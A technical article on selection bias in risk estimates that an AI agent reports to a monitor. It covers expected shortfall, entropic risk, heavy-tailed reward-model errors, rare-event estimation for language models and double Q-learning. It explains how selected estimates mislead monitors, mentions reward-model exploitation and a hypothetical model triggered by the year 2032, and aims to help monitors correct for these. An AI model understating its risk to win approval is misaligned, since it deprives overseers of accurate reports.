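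As data become scarcer, the reported shortfall falls while the true one rises, so the estimate, as Caccioli and colleagues write, "seems to be the most encouraging where it becomes the most misleading". At the critical ratio, where the method breaks down, the reported shortfall reaches zero and the true shortfall of the chosen portfolio becomes infinite.

Averaging over a larger share of cases helps less than one might expect. At the 70% level, which uses the worst 30% of observations, keeping the excess to 10% still requires 14 observations per asset. Fitting a normal distribution to all the data and calculating the shortfall from it cuts the requirement for 100 stocks from 3,500 observations to 682. But this assumes the investor has picked the right kind of distribution, and Varga-Haszonits and Kondor had already found that fitting reduces the instability without removing it. Real returns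 have more extreme values than a normal distribution, so Caccioli and colleagues regard their error estimates as a lower bound.

An agent that picks one action from a list of ten cannot bet on one action and against another, so it won't encounter the infinite error. Caccioli and colleagues note that an investor barred from betting against assets would also avoid that instability. For a short list, using expected shortfall mainly adds noise. The portfolio results apply more closely to an agent that tunes many continuous settings at once, especially if it can offset one exposure with another.

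### A risk measure that is too low before any choice

Some measures of severe risk are biased even for a single action. Entropic risk is one of them. For a loss ℓ it is

(1/λ) × ln( average of exp(λℓ) )

where λ expresses how strongly the decision-maker dislikes large losses. As λ approaches zero, entropic risk approaches the ordinary average loss. For larger λ, the exponential gives a few extreme losses most of the weight. The result is the certain loss that the decision-maker would consider just as bad as the gamble.

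Sadana, Delage and Georghiou (2024), in *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization*, distinguish two reasons why estimates of entropic risk tend to be too low. The average of exp(λℓ) over a sample is unbiased, but its logarithm is biased downward. The logarithm rises more slowly as its input grows, so an average that is too high raises the result less than an average that is too low by the same amount reduces it. This is Jensen's inequality again, applied here to a single action. Choosing the action with the lowest estimate then adds a second bias, the optimizer's curse.

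In the running example, suppose an outage causes a loss of 5 units and λ is 1. An action with a 2% risk of an outage then has an average loss of 0.1 and an entropic risk of 1.37. With 100 runs of a single action, the estimated entropic risk averages 1.21, which is 12% too low. If the agent tests ten such actions and reports the lowest estimate, that estimate averages 0.22, which is 84% too low. Selection causes most of this underestimate, but fresh data on the chosen action would remove only the part due to selection and leave the 12%.

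With more extreme losses, the first bias can be serious by itself. Sadana and colleagues consider a choice among three projects whose losses are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 times the same random quantity, with λ set to 3. They drew 10,000 observations in each of 1,000 repetitions. The plain sample estimate, the usual bootstrap (which redraws from the observed data) and the Optimizer's Information Criterion all clearly understated the risk of the second and third projects. Leave-one-out cross-validation gave estimates below the true risk in more than 75% of the repetitions, but a few very high results pulled their average above it. The comparison isolates the first bias because it covers the estimates for each project without simulating the choice. That bias still matters for choosing, since it makes the riskier projects look safer than they are.

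Sadana and colleagues correct the bias by simulating it, as Menchero and colleagues did for portfolios. They draw artificial samples from a distribution fitted to the losses and add the median understatement in those samples to the original estimate. If the distribution is fitted in the standard way, by maximum likelihood, it lacks the extreme losses that the original sample happened to miss, so the correction is too small. Fitting the distribution to match how the risk estimate varies across parts of the data removed much of the bias. Fitting it to the largest loss in each part tended to overcorrect, which may be the better error for a monitor. In an insurance example, an insurer that tuned its pricing model with uncorrected estimates had significantly higher risk on new data.

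### When the errors have heavy tails

A rough count of the candidates was good enough earlier because the largest of K normally distributed errors grows slowly, roughly like √(2 ln K). The largest error grows much faster if the errors have a heavy tail. If the probability of an error larger than x falls in proportion to x^-a, the largest of K errors grows like K^(1/a). Going from 10 to 10,000 candidates multiplies the largest normal error by 2.5 on average, from 1.54 to 3.85 standard deviations. It multiplies the largest heavy-tailed error by about 10 when a is 3, and by about 32 when a is 2.

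*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also covers an intermediate case, in which the probability of an error falls with its size x like exp(−x^θ). The largest of K such errors grows like (ln K)^(1/θ), which is √(ln K) for normal errors (θ = 2) and (ln K)² for θ = 1/2.

For an agent that picks the lowest risk, only underestimates matter, and their size is often limited because an estimated probability cannot fall below zero, and neither can an expected loss unless gains offset losses. Heavy-tailed underestimates are a concern when the agent estimates a loss net of gains, or the logarithm of a risk. If an agent's errors are normal on a log scale with a standard deviation of one power of ten, the lowest estimate for ten equally risky actions is on average 1.54 powers of ten too low, or about 1/35 of the true risk.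 With heavy tails, the agent might occasionally report a risk of one in a billion for an action that fails once in a hundred tries. How far an estimate falls below a fixed approval threshold does not affect approval, but it matters if the monitor multiplies the reported risk by a very large potential loss.

Heavy tails also affect whether selection finds better actions. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses this for language models trained on human ratings. During training, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares how likely each model is to produce the same outputs. Kwa and colleagues write the score as U = V + X, where V is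 the answer's true value and X is the reward model's error, and call a distribution heavy-tailed if its tail falls more slowly than any exponential.

If the original model's scores are heavy-tailed, another model can provably have an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the original.

1. Pick a very high score t and raise the probability of scoring above t to c/t, leaving everything else nearly unchanged.
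2. The average score rises by at least about c, since outcomes worth at least t now happen a fraction c/t of the time.
3. The penalty is roughly c/t times the logarithm of how much more likely those outcomes have become. For a heavy tail, this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the penalty shrinks to zero as t increases.

With an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to t, so the penalty does not vanish and the trick fails. With a heavy-tailed error, the new model's high scores can come entirely from errors, leaving it no more useful than the original. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The theorem proves that such models exist, but not that training will produce them.

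Another of their results is closer to an agent's choice among actions. Suppose the agent accepts any action whose score exceeds a threshold, and errors are independent of true values. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than the true values, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value of accepted actions back to that of a random action. If the errors have very light tails and the true values have no upper limit, that average rises without limit. In the earlier decomposition's terms, an agent with heavy-tailed errors can have both a large margin and a large regret, whereas with normal errors part of the winner's lead was always real. The independence assumption is doubtful, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge, since a reward model's mistakes probably depend on the kind of answer being scored.

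Kwa and colleagues looked for evidence of heavy-tailed errors in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores looked approximately normal on 16,000 texts written by a chat model, but were ambiguous on random strings of tokens. The smaller model's scores on random strings looked approximately normal. A direct search for high-scoring strings found only modest scores, on texts that the chat model would almost never write. These tests measured scores, not errors, but light-tailed scores make light-tailed errors likely.

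*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimated the tail of the score distribution separately for each of 500 prompts and found tails ranging from light to heavy. This doesn't contradict Kwa and colleagues, because the scores lie between 0 and 1 and "heavy" here means that many answers score close to the maximum. In tests that selected the highest-scoring of up to 1,024 answers to mathematics and multiple-choice questions, accuracy typically rose at first and then declined as the number of candidates grew, even though the scores kept improving. A bounded score can therefore also mislead an agent badly if its errors are concentrated among the top candidates.

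Zhang and colleagues agree that common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They also trained a language model to search for token sequences that exploit a particular reward model. With the usual KL penalty, the distribution of scores developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and the score from a second reward model rose and then fell. A different penalty, which gives more weight to large changes in the probability of rare outputs, reduced both effects. The shape of the error distribution therefore depends on how the candidates were generated. A monitor that checks an agent's risk estimates on ordinary actions may find light-tailed errors and still face heavy-tailed ones if the agent searches hard for actions that look safe.

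### Getting more out of limited data

Several methods estimate tail risks with fewer runs than simple counting needs. Each replaces the missing data with an assumption.

Importance sampling makes failures more common in simulation, then weights the results to correct for the change. The agent might alter its simulator so that outages happen in 10% of runs instead of 0.1%, and weight each outage by how much less likely that run was under the original settings. In the ideal case, every outage gets a weight of 1/100. The estimates for ten actions with a true risk of 0.1% then have the same relative bias as the 10% row of the first table, which is 43% instead of 100% with the same 100 runs. In practice the weights vary, which adds noise. If the altered simulator never triggers some kind of failure, the estimates for all ten actions may miss it, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

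A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can occasionally give a harmful answer to a query it usually handles well. Angell, Singhal and colleagues estimate this risk with importance sampling in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Their method required 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simply running the query repeatedly, according to *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, which presents a method that needs even fewer.

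Subset simulation breaks a rare failure into a chain of more common steps. It might first estimate how often the system's load gets unusually high, then how often a high load leads to a backlog, and then how often a backlog leads to an outage. If each step has a probability of about 0.1, five steps reach a probability of 10^-5. Wang and colleagues estimate that this takes roughly 100,000 runs, compared with 10 million for direct sampling. The method needs a score that shows how close a run came to failure, and a way to start new runs from the near misses. Wang and colleagues learn the score from labelled examples, so they need to have seen some failures already. For attempts to make a chatbot break its rules, their estimates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average, though the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. They also prove a bound that holds even if the user stops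 early, but it only limits how far the estimate can exceed the true probability. A monitor worried about selection bias needs a limit on how far the estimate can fall below the true probability.

For language models, researchers can also estimate the probability of rare outputs from the model's internal values. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* defines the task as estimating how often a model's output has a given property when its inputs come from a specified distribution, and tests this for single output tokens. One of its methods, described in the slides for *Estimating Rare Language Model Outputs*, uses the scores the model gives every possible next token on n sampled inputs. It splits each set of scores into a part along one important direction and a remainder, then combines every first part with every remainder. This yields n² artificial cases from n real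 ones, so 1,000 inputs can reveal an output with a probability near one in a million. The method works only to the extent that the two parts vary independently. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) targets probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-9 by multiplying conditional probabilities over a series of score levels, much as subset simulation does. It also proposes a way to score such estimates that accounts for the different consequences of underestimates and overestimates.

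When losses vary in size, moderate losses can help estimate extreme ones. The peaks-over-threshold method keeps all losses above some threshold and fits a generalized Pareto distribution to their excesses over it. For most common distributions, this describes the tail well once the threshold is high enough. Suppose 5% of 1,000 runs lose more than 10 units, and the fit gives a scale of 4 and a shape of 0.3, where a larger shape means a heavier tail. The estimated average loss in the worst 0.1% of cases is then 58 units. Without the fit, only one run would be available to estimate this average. But with 50 observations above the threshold, the shape is uncertain by about 0.2, and if it is really 0.5, the average is 115 units. An agent that compares ten such estimates will tend to choose an action whose fitted shape is too low, so the selection bias remains.

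A high threshold leaves little data to fit, while a low one includes losses that the fitted distribution describes badly. Troop, Godin and Yu (2021), in *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR*, estimate the error from a low threshold and subtract it, which lets them use more of the data. Their method assumes a heavy tail with a finite average. No threshold helps if the worst failures have a different cause from the moderate ones and have not yet occurred.

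An agent may only need to know which action has the lightest tail. Ahn and Kim (2025), in *Data-Driven Sequential Sampling for Tail Risk Mitigation*, rank actions by their tail index, which is higher when the probability of large losses falls off more slowly. They prove that if one action has the lowest index, it is also the safest as measured by the probability of an extreme loss, expected shortfall and two related measures, as long as the losses are extreme enough. Their method gives more simulation runs to the actions that are hardest to tell apart, and it picks the right action more often than direct comparison does when the events are very rare relative to the number of runs.

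This ranking assumes that every action's losses follow a power law in the tail, and it may hold only for very large losses. Suppose action A loses more than x with probability 1/x², and action B with probability 0.01/x. A has the lower index, but it is ten times as likely as B to lose more than 10 units, and B is more likely to exceed a given loss only when that loss is above 100. The index also doesn't provide a probability or expected loss, so the agent would still need a separate estimate of the risk to report.

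Better sampling also doesn't ensure that the tests resemble real use. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, describes a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests that never present that year would find no failures, so the estimated risk would be close to zero even though the model would fail routinely once the date arrived. Partly for this reason, the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* looks for ways to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from a model's internal workings, without first finding an input that causes one. The experiments Hilton reports used transformers with one to four layers, which are much smaller than the models that operate software as agents.

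## Checking the chosen action with fresh data

The simplest way to correct selection bias is to estimate the chosen action's risk again, using only a new sample. In the running example, the agent picks the action with the fewest simulated outages, discards that count, simulates the action 100 more times and reports the new share of outages. This new estimate averages 2%, the true risk, whereas the original averaged 0.25%.

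A single fresh estimate can still be far off. An action with a 2% risk has a 13% chance of causing no outage in 100 new runs, and a monitor with a 1% approval threshold would then approve it. Without the fresh runs, the monitor would approve it 76% of the time. If the monitor approves only actions that cause no outage in the check, it needs 149 fresh runs to reduce the 13% chance of approving this action to below 5%.

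*Low-Complexity Methods for Estimation After Parameter Selection* (2019) proves that this correction works under any selection rule, as long as the second estimate is unbiased by itself. Across all the cases in which the agent chose, say, the third action, the new runs had no influence on that choice, so they still average out at the third action's true risk. The same holds for every other action. The monitor therefore doesn't need the number of candidates, the noise or the selection rule, all of which the bias formula requires. A method that chooses with one set of estimates and evaluates with an independent set is called a double estimator. Double Q-learning applies the idea to tasks with many steps.

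### Using both samples

The first sample can't provide an unbiased estimate of the chosen action's risk by itself. *Bayesian methods to overcome the winner's curse in genetic studies* (2009) cites a proof by Stallard, Todd and Whitehead for medical trials. If researchers use a sample to select treatment A over treatment B, no estimate of A's effect from that sample alone is unbiased, given that A was selected.

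Pooling the two samples is a natural compromise, and *Estimation of the Selected Treatment Mean in Two-Stage Drop-the-Losers Design* (2022) identifies the pooled average as the maximum likelihood estimate. In the running example, pooling the original 100 runs with 100 fresh ones gives an average estimate of 1.12%, still well below the true rate of 2%. The pooled estimate is typically closer to the true rate than the estimate from the fresh runs alone, with a root mean squared error of 1.14 percentage points compared with 1.40, but most of its errors understate the risk. With a 1% threshold, the monitor would approve the action 34% of the time using the pooled estimate, compared with 13% using the fresh runs alone.

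Robertson, Prevost and Bowden (2016), in *Accounting for selection and correlation*, give a formula that uses both samples without bias. For independent, normally distributed errors and an agent that picks the lowest estimated risk, it becomes

unbiased estimate = P + (τ²/s) × φ(W)/Φ(W), with W = (X₂ − P) × s/σ²

Here P is the pooled estimate, weighted by precision, and X₂ is the second-lowest estimate in the first sample. The noise has standard deviation σ in the first sample and τ in the fresh one, and s is √(σ² + τ²). φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution functions.

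Suppose both samples have a noise of 1 percentage point, and the chosen action scored 1% at first and 3% in the check, so the pooled estimate P is 2%. If the runner-up scored 1.5%, the formula gives 2.9%, close to the fresh estimate, because luck could easily have put the chosen action ahead when the first scores were so close. If the runner-up scored 5%, the formula gives 2.0%, the same as P.

The formula doesn't suit counts close to zero, which are far from normally distributed. It also requires a known selection rule. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I* (2021), a review of medical trials that change course midway, notes that unbiased estimators of this kind don't apply when researchers make arbitrary changes. An agent that chooses without a known rule should therefore report the fresh estimate alone. Other ways to keep using the first sample include confidence limits that account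 for the selection and a randomised selection rule.

Robertson and colleagues applied the method to genetic variants linked to Crohn's disease. Researchers had picked the variants from a genome-wide scan and measured them again in new patients. For 9 of the 11 variants, the link was weaker in the follow-up. The top-ranked variant had an odds ratio of 1.55 in the scan (1 would mean no link) and 1.16 in the follow-up. Pooling the two sets of data gave 1.39, and a version of the formula that treats the variants as independent gave 1.16.

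### The lowest achievable risk is a separate target

A fresh estimate is unbiased for r(c), the true risk of the action the agent chose, which is what a monitor needs when deciding whether to approve that action. Someone asking how safely the task could be done at all needs r(s), the lowest true risk in the candidate set, which the fresh estimate overstates by the average regret.

No general unbiased estimator of r(s) exists. Van Hasselt cites proofs from 1968 for two normal distributions and from 1985 for any number of options. As the true risks vary, the lowest of them changes slope abruptly where two actions tie for lowest. The average of a reasonable estimator varies smoothly with the true risks, so it cannot match this abrupt change.

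Van Hasselt compares two ways of estimating the best achievable value. The first takes the highest estimate. The second, cross-validation, divides the data into parts, chooses an action using all but one part, evaluates it on the part left out, repeats this for each part, and averages the results. He states his theorems for maximising value, so the signs below are reversed for risk.

- The lowest estimate is on average too low for r(s), as the earlier proof showed.
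- Cross-validation is on average too high for r(s) if it has any chance of choosing an action that isn't the safest. If all the actions are equally risky, it is unbiased.
- Either bias can be the larger one. For some sets of actions, cross-validation has the larger bias however many parts it uses.
- The variance of either estimate is at most the sum of the candidates' noise variances, if cross-validation uses parts of equal size.

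A calculation with two actions shows how much the target matters. Suppose each action's risk estimate from all the data has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The split method chooses an action with half the data and estimates its risk with the other half. A negative bias means the estimate is too low on average.

| Gap between the true risks | Lowest estimate, as a measure of r(s) | Split method, as a measure of r(s) | Lowest estimate, as a measure of r(c) | Split method, as a measure of r(c) |
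|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.56 | 0 | −0.56 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.20 | +0.31 | −0.44 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.05 | +0.32 | −0.21 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.01 | +0.20 | −0.06 | 0 |

When the gap is 2, the split method has no bias if the target is r(c). If the target is r(s), its bias is +0.32, six times the size of the lowest estimate's bias. Leaving out one observation at a time instead of half the data reduces the +0.32 to about +0.16, which is still three times the size of the lowest estimate's bias.

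Van Hasselt found the same reversals in simulations of online advertising, where the aim was to estimate the best click rate. With 300,000 visitors and 30 ads whose true click rates ran from 2% to 5%, the highest observed rate was the most accurate estimate. With 3,000 ads it was the least accurate, because each ad had only 100 visitors and many ads had nearly the same true rate. He concludes that no version of either method is always best. The choice is easier for a monitor that needs r(c), because only evaluation on separate data removes the bias.

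### A classifier tested on pure noise

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, and its error rate works like a risk, since lower is better. In *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, Varma and Simon (2006) generated sets of 40 cases, 20 in each of two classes, with 6,000 random measurements per case. The measurements were unrelated to the classes, so every classifier had a true error rate of 50%.

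Varma and Simon tried many settings, estimated the error rate of each by cross-validation and kept the setting with the lowest estimate. That estimate averaged 41.7% for support vector machines and 37.8% for shrunken centroids, another type of classifier. Nested cross-validation, which repeats the whole search for settings without the test case, gave 54.2% for shrunken centroids. Van Hasselt compares the 54.2% with the 41.7%, but the two figures come from different classifiers.

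He attributes the extra 4.2 points to the upward bias of cross-validation. But by his own theorem, cross-validation should be unbiased here, because all settings were equally bad. Varma and Simon attribute the extra points to training the classifier on 39 cases instead of 40 in each nested test, but one more case of pure noise would not have helped.

A more likely cause is that the test case and the training cases were not independent. Removing one case from a balanced set of 40 leaves 19 cases of its class and 20 of the other. A classifier with no signal to use tends to guess the more common class, which is the wrong one for the removed case. Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007) describe this effect in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*. Austin, Pe’er and Korem (2025) prove in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* that leaving out one case at a time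 always creates this dependence. Nested cross-validation need not produce such a bias. In simulations on pure noise, *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* found no deviation from chance.

An agent can run into a similar problem if it splits a fixed set of test cases. Suppose each of ten actions fails in exactly 4 of 200 cases, a rate of 2%. The agent picks the action with the fewest failures in a random 100 cases and checks it on the other 100. Because every action has 4 failures in total, one with few in the first half must have more in the second, and the check gives an average failure rate of 3.4%. Checking with new independent runs avoids this problem.

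### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose the agent has ten actions to choose from and can do 1,000 simulated runs. If it gives each action 100 runs and splits them in half, it uses 500 runs for checking, but only 50 of those involve the chosen action. The noise in the resulting estimate is 2.0 percentage points. If the agent instead runs each action 50 times, chooses, and then uses the other 500 runs on the chosen action, the noise falls to 0.63 points. It is therefore much better to do the checking runs after choosing, when the agent can.

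Either plan leaves less data for choosing. This does no harm in the running example, because all the actions are equally risky, but it can when their risks differ. Suppose two actions have true risks of 1% and 3%. With 100 runs each, the agent picks the riskier one 16% of the time, and the chosen action's true risk averages 1.31%. With 50 runs each, the agent picks the riskier one 25% of the time, and the average rises to 1.50%. Checking with fresh data measures this extra risk accurately but doesn't remove it.

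The best way to divide the data between choosing and checking depends on the candidates. In the two-action calculation behind the table, halving the data for choosing raises the average true risk of the chosen action by at most 0.17 times the noise, which happens when the gap between the true risks is about two and a half times the noise. A wrong choice does little harm when the gap is much smaller and is rare when the gap is much larger. An agent with many similar candidates can therefore use more of its data for the check.

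### Swapping the halves

If the agent can't collect new data, it can use cross-fitting. It splits its existing data in half, chooses an action with the first half and evaluates it with the second, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. In simulations, *Valuing Winners* found that cross-fitting had the least bias when the options were about equally good, but that choosing with all the data always gave the lowest regret.

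The two halves may favour different actions, though. With ten equally risky actions, they agree only one time in ten, and when they disagree, the average doesn't describe either action. The agent might then take the action that did better in its check, but this is a new selection. If each half has 50 runs per action, the agent would report 1.2% on average instead of 2%.

The agent can instead make its final choice with all the data and report the cross-fitted average. That average estimates the risk of choices made with half the data, which are usually somewhat riskier than the final one, so the reported risk tends to be too high. Splitting the data into more parts reduces this error but may not remove it. In a portfolio example with 40 assets and 100 observations, *Optimizer's Information Criterion* found that cross-validation with five parts overestimated the cost, while the plain average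 underestimated it.

The usual margin of error for a cross-fitted average is also too narrow when the options are tied. An action that does well by luck in the first half of the data will tend to be chosen from that half. If it is also chosen from the second half, the same luck lowers its risk estimate, which comes from the first half. The two risk estimates are therefore correlated. For two equally good options with normal errors, *Valuing Winners* calculates a correlation of 1/π, or 0.32, which makes the true margin of error about 15% wider than the usual formula gives.

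### When both samples share an error

Fresh data remove the bias only if the new estimate is itself unbiased. Suppose the agent's simulator runs on the unusually quiet week of traffic from the earlier example and misses three outages in four. Each action still has a true risk of 2%, but a simulated run has only a 0.5% chance of an outage. After testing ten actions 100 times each, the agent almost always reports 0% for the one it chooses. A fresh set of 100 runs averages 0.5%, which removes half a percentage point of the error and leaves 1.5 points.

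Running the check for longer doesn't remove the simulator's error. With 10,000 fresh runs, the estimate is about 0.5%, with noise of 0.07 percentage points. A second set of 10,000 runs would give nearly the same estimate, and both would be about a quarter of the true risk. If r is the true risk, b the simulator's error, and e₁ and e₂ the chance errors in the two samples, the estimates are r + b + e₁ and r + b + e₂. The monitor can't detect b by comparing them, because b cancels in the difference.

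In this example, the simulator understates every action's risk equally. If it understates some risks more than others, the agent will tend to choose an action whose risk is understated more than most, and a fresh sample from the same simulator will understate that risk again. Suppose ten actions have the same true risk, and the simulator's errors vary between them with a standard deviation of 1. The earlier formula for normal errors gives the following biases.

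| Chance noise when choosing | Bias of the original estimate | Bias of a fresh estimate from the same simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.18 | −1.09 |
| 0.5 | −1.72 | −1.38 |
| 0 | −1.54 | −1.54 |

More simulation reduces the bias of the original estimate but increases the bias that remains after the check. With less chance noise, the simulator's flaws have more influence on the choice. Without any noise, they completely determine the choice, and the fresh sample repeats the original result.

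A check from another source, such as a different simulator or a small trial on the live service, can correct this, but it helps less when the two sources share the same errors. If a second simulator's errors vary by the same amount as the first's and have a correlation of 0.3 with them, the remaining bias in the top row falls from 1.09 to 0.33. The errors of two simulators built from the same traffic records may be much more highly correlated.

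### Reusing the held-out data

Held-out data, which the agent sets aside for the check, stop being fresh once their results influence the action. Suppose the agent checks an action on 100 held-out traffic scenarios and finds that two cause outages. It changes the action to handle those two and repeats the check, which now shows no outages. If the scenarios are a small sample of everything that could happen, and the changes help only with those two, the true risk is still almost 2%.

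The bias can return even if the agent never looks at the individual failures. *Validation strategies for target prediction methods* warns that repeatedly tuning a model on the same split of training and test data is likely to cause selection bias, because the model may fit that test data in particular. The self-improvement loops that Hu and Tang studied had this problem because every round reused the same questions.

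The risk estimate is still biased if the agent checks each action with new data but reports only the check that passed. Suppose every action has a 2% risk of an outage, and the agent checks one action after another, each with 100 new runs, until one shows no outage. The chance that at least one action passes is 51% after five attempts and 76% after ten. The 76% is the same as in the original example because the agent is again searching ten samples of 100 runs for one without an outage.

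The monitor can prevent this by keeping the held-out data out of the agent's reach and recording every check, including the failures. If the monitor allows ten attempts, it can also make each check stricter. To keep the total chance of approving one of these actions at 13%, each check would need 211 fresh runs with no outage, compared with 100 for a single attempt.

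## Learned risk estimates in multi-step tasks

In a task with several steps, the agent chooses an action at each step, and its risk estimate for an early action depends on what it expects to do later. If selection has made the later estimates too low, the error carries over to the earlier ones.

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions. From a given state, such as the current configuration of a computer service, the program takes an action that leads to a new state and brings a reward or a cost. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. A value function estimates the total reward that will follow from an action, and a cost value function estimates the total harm.

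Let Q(s, a) be the estimated total cost of taking action a in state s and carrying on from there. Q-learning, a standard method, revises this estimate after each step. For costs, the update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [c + γ × min Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here c is the cost just incurred, s′ is the new state, and the minimum is over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves, and the discount factor γ, usually just below 1, gives later costs less weight. The program learns from its own estimate at the next state, without waiting for the task to end. But that estimate is biased because it is the lowest of several, and the update carries the bias into the estimate for the previous state.

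### How the bias reaches earlier steps

Suppose the service update in the running example takes two stages, with ten possible actions at each. Every action has a 2% risk of an outage, and the work continues after one, so the task causes 4 outages per 100 attempts on average. The agent simulates each action 100 times and doesn't discount later outages.

1. For the second stage, the agent takes the lowest of ten estimates, which averages 0.25 outages per 100 attempts.
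2. It adds this figure to its estimate for every first-stage action. These totals average 2.25 instead of 4, before the agent has made any choice at the first stage.
3. It picks the first-stage action with the lowest total, which averages about 0.5.

The bias is now 3.5 outages per 100 attempts, twice that of a single choice. Half of it comes from an error shared by all ten first-stage totals, so comparing them won't reveal it. Rerunning only the chosen first-stage action would raise the reported figure to just 2.25, so the monitor needs fresh runs of both stages. If each first-stage action led to its own set of ten second-stage actions, the reported figure would be even lower, at 0.36, because the agent would also favour the first-stage action whose second-stage actions happened to look safest.

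If every step of a long task adds the same error b, the total error approaches b/(1 − γ), which is 20b when γ is 0.95 and 100b when γ is 0.99.

Van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning* (2010), showed how large the error can get when a program learns the value of roulette bets. The player can place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or walk away for a payoff of $0. After 100,000 updates of every action, Q-learning's estimates for the bets were all between $22.63 and $22.67. A learning rate that fell more slowly reduced them to about $9.60. In either case, a program that chose the action with the highest estimate would keep betting indefinitely. The estimates differ by only a few cents because every bet leads back to the same state, so the same error is added to each estimate.

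### Separate estimates for choosing and evaluating

Double Q-learning applies the double estimator at every step. The program keeps two estimates, Q_A and Q_B, and picks one at random to update after each step. When it picks Q_A, the update for costs is

Q_A(s, a) ← Q_A(s, a) + α × [c + γ × Q_B(s′, a*) − Q_A(s, a)]

where a* is the action with the lowest Q_A in the new state. Q_A chooses the action and Q_B evaluates it. When the program updates Q_B, they swap roles. Each learns from different experiences, though the separation isn't perfect, since each estimate is built partly from the other's values. To decide what to do next, the program can average the two, so it still uses all its experience. At roulette, double Q-learning approached the true values much faster than Q-learning.

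The second estimate is biased in the opposite direction. Van Hasselt proves that, as with a single choice, it overstates the lowest achievable cost whenever the program might choose wrongly. This bias matters more for a learning program than for a monitor, because the program needs to estimate the next state's cost once it has learned to choose well, and it passes the excess back to earlier states.

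If the program stores its estimates in a table and gathers unlimited experience, the noise averages out and double Q-learning provably reaches the optimal values. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) examines the case where the noise persists, as it does when a neural network only approximates the values. In its example, a program can stay where it is for a reward of 1.1 per step, or move to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. With γ at 0.99, staying is worth 110 and moving is worth 100. Every estimate has a random error between −1 and 1.

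If the program already estimates its current state's value at 110, staying looks better by 10, and the noise is too small to reverse the choice. If it estimates the value at 100.2, staying looks better by only about 0.3, so the program stays 62% of the time. The average value of choosing that way is again 100.2, so the choices confirm the low estimate and make it a fixed point too. A third fixed point is 101.2, where the program stays 93% of the time.

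Ren and colleagues prove that every fixed point in their model is the true value of an erratic policy that the noise produces. In the terms of the earlier decomposition, the estimate is right and the whole loss is regret. With costs instead of rewards, a program at such a point would report its risk correctly while taking more risk than it needed to. The program may eventually leave the fixed point, since Ren and colleagues compare these points to places where learning slows down rather than stops.

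### Neural networks that share their errors

It is hard to keep two estimates independent with neural networks. Double DQN, the best-known deep version of Double Q-learning, chooses an action with the current network and evaluates it with an older copy of the same network, so the two estimates share much of their error. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) compared Double DQN's predictions with the scores it then achieved in 57 Atari games. Double DQN overestimated in every game except *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agents rarely scored at all.

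They then trained two estimates, each updated using the other, as in the original method. This reduced the overestimation in 42 games and improved play in 47, though the predictions were generally still too high. The two estimates shared every layer of the network except the last and were trained on the same store of past experience. With two separate networks, the predictions were often too low, and separate stores of experience lowered them further. In the 11 games used for this test, separating both the networks and the stores made play much worse.

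Less biased versions didn't reliably play better. The version with shared layers scored 31% above Double DQN overall, and the version with separate networks scored 23% above it. A developer who cares mainly about performance therefore has a reason to leave some of the bias in. These experiments concerned rewards, but they show that a double method doesn't guarantee unbiased estimates, so a monitor would have to compare the predictions with what happened.

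### Why the smaller of two estimates is reckless for harm

Many programs that control simulated robots use another variant, clipped double Q-learning, which trains two estimates and uses the smaller. This is cautious for rewards because it offsets the tendency to overestimate them. But the smaller estimate of harm is the more optimistic one, so using it adds to the selection bias, and a cautious program would use the larger estimate instead.

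Suppose the agent in the running example has two independent risk estimates for each action, each based on 100 runs, and every action has a true risk of 2%.

| Figure used for each action | Average for a single action | Average for the lowest of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller of the two | 1.24% | 0.06% |
| Mean of the two | 2.00% | 0.65% |
| Larger of the two | 2.76% | 1.01% |

Using the larger estimate overstates the risk of an action the agent didn't select but understates the risk of the chosen action by half. A rule that looks too cautious when tested on single actions can therefore be too lax when the agent chooses among several.

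Errors in cost estimates also do more damage than errors in reward estimates. According to *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024), a reward estimate can be far off and still be useful if it ranks the actions correctly, but a cost estimate has to be right in absolute terms because the program compares it with a limit. Their program multiplies cost by a penalty weight that rises when the estimated cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. If the true cost is slightly above the limit and the estimate slightly below, the weight falls when it should rise, and the program learns to take more risk.

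### Measuring and correcting underestimated cost

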